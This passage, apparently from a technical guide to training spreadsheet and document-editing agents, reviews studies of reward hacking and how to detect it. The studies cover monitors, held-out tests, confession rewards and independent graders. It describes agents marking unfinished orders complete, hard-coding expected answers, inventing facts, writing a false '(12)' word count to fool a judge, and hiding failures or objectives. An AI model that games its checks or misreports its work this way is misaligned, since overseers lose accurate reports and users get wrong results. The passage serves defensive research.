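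Combining a stronger judge, a lower threshold and easier tasks worked well in two other settings. It cut the rate at which a medical chat model agreed with patients' wrong diagnoses by about 23 percentage points, to the level reached in training without the loophole. In a task where the model padded biographies with invented facts, it cut cheating by 86 points, while the equivalent improvements to the probe cut cheating by only 9 points.

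These results all come from one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about. Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring cannot replace careful design of the training task. For documents, that means fixing a check that accepts typed numbers before using a model to look for agents that type them.

### Penalties can hit honest failures

A monitor must also distinguish cheating from ordinary failure, or its penalty will discourage agents from attempting hard tasks. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested this with an agent that had to match orders to delivery records. The agent's visible score was the share of orders marked complete, so it could cheat by marking unfinished orders complete or removing them from the list. In 60 runs, it tried one of these tricks 14 times and failed without cheating 35 times.

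| Monitor | Cheating caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, strict list of tricks | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, broader definition | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broader definition | 9 | 1 |
| Program with two rules | 14 | 1 |

The program's rules closely match the definitions of cheating used to label the runs, so its result is less impressive than it looks. The comparison still supports using code to catch tricks the designer knows. Models may not catch the unknown ones either. Gemini flagged none of the 30 runs in which scripted agents raised their score by adding extra orders. It usually described the action correctly but did not identify it as manipulation.

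For OBM-032, a program can safely penalise an agent for typing an approved figure into an unused cell on a hidden sheet. It should not penalise an unchanged chart as cheating, because the agent may simply have failed to edit it, and the failed target check already lowers the reward.

### Model judges and held-out tests

Another way to detect cheating is to hide some tests from the agent. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared this method with model judges on 154 programming problems. The agent's folder contained the test script and most of the test cases, with their answers. The researchers hid 30 percent of each problem's cases, up to ten.

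Among submissions from three coding agents, 14 passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these had cheated, and three used a rule of thumb that worked only on some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The hidden tests also missed three solutions from Claude Code that relied on a rule of thumb. These passed every test because no test covered the inputs on which they failed.

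The judges did better on problems with clear answers. GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, and two older models made no errors. But the sample had only 12 positive cases, and people did not check every solution that the detectors passed. The judges also read one short program at a time, which is easier than inspecting a workbook with 40 sheets. The result doesn't contradict Wong and colleagues, since nobody was training these agents to fool the judge.

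Nine of the problems had tests that rejected some valid answers. Codex hard-coded the expected answers in four of those nine, but in only one of the other 145. Nine is a small sample, but the difference suggests that false fails can also encourage agents to hard-code answers. If a document checker accepts only one wording of a conclusion, an agent may do better by guessing the expected wording than by writing a clear sentence.

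### Paying for an honest account

Smyth and colleagues warn that a single score for the edited file and the agent's report can penalise an honest admission. Adding a bonus for honesty to that score can teach the agent to give up early.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from the main answer. After finishing its answer, the model writes a confession that states what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any uncertainties. Another model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it.

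OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases.

In one experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge to reward both a model's main answers and its confessions about them. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, but the judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whatever its real length. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the main answers, yet the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

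Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is the easier way to earn the second reward, which is given for the confession. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a task and a 50 percent chance of fooling its grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average for the main answer. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but the model can instead point to the exact place where it cheated, which a judge can easily verify. If this convinces the judge more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than lying.

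The argument is plausible, but the word-count experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the honesty reward. False word counts are easy to recognise and admit, so the confessions might have improved somewhat without it. In later tests, training generally made the model more likely to admit bad behaviour clearly, but results got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In that test, the model often admitted that it had given wrong answers but didn't say why.

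Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, also obtained more honest self-reports, using a different method. They fine-tuned models to report on themselves and then questioned them about hidden objectives. The answers identified those objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, while a model without the training lied and scored zero.

Confessions fail mostly when the model is confused about what it did. This seriously limits their use in document editing, because an agent that missed a script failure can't report it unless it first reopens the saved files.

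A document grader can check an agent's report more easily than OpenAI's judge can, because it already has a list of the failed checks. If an agent corrects everything in OBM-032 except the chart, the middle rule gives the file 0.25. A report stating that the chart still shows the old total could earn full marks for honesty, while one stating that everything agrees could earn none. The training program would apply the advantage calculated from the file's score to the work, and the advantage calculated from the report's score only to the report.

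The honesty score should compare the agent's claims with the files and logs, not reward a candid tone. Yang and colleagues mention a system trained to predict the output of an agent's tools. It inserted assurances of success, which raised its scores from the judge without making it more accurate. Admissions of possible error can be just as empty, so an agent that says "the chart may be wrong" after every edit should lose marks when the chart is right.

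Users also need to see the admission. OpenAI's models sometimes confessed to things they had hidden in the main answer. A confession that only the developer sees may help the developer, but the analyst still takes the wrong chart into the meeting. A product could show the confession to the user, or the developer could also score the ordinary closing message for accuracy.

### Setting up the training run

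An agent may be able to copy reference answers within its reach or a previous attempt's output left in a shared workspace. Preventing this matters even more in training than in a benchmark, because training would reward every successful copy.

The designer should also hold some checks out of training. These should be variations on the training checks, because holding out an entire obligation, such as keeping the formula, would leave the agent with no reward for meeting it. For example, training could test a formula by changing one source cell, and the held-out check could change a different cell or use a workbook with another layout. An agent that had learned to satisfy only the training check would then fail. Dropping criteria at random during training is not a substitute, because the agent eventually trains on all of them. A few held-out checks should stay unused until the end, because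 the others are no longer independent if the designer keeps adjusting the reward until the score on them improves.

During training, an independent grader should score a random sample of the same files without affecting the reward. Another language model with similar instructions may not be independent enough, because the tricks that fooled one judge in Wong and colleagues' runs also fooled three others. Native-state checks written separately from the training grader are safer, alongside the blind human reviews.

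If the training reward rises while the independent score stays flat or falls, the designer should pause the run and open the files where the two graders disagree. Once the faulty check is repaired, restarting from a copy of the agent saved before the scores diverged is safer, because the later copy may already have learned to exploit the fault.
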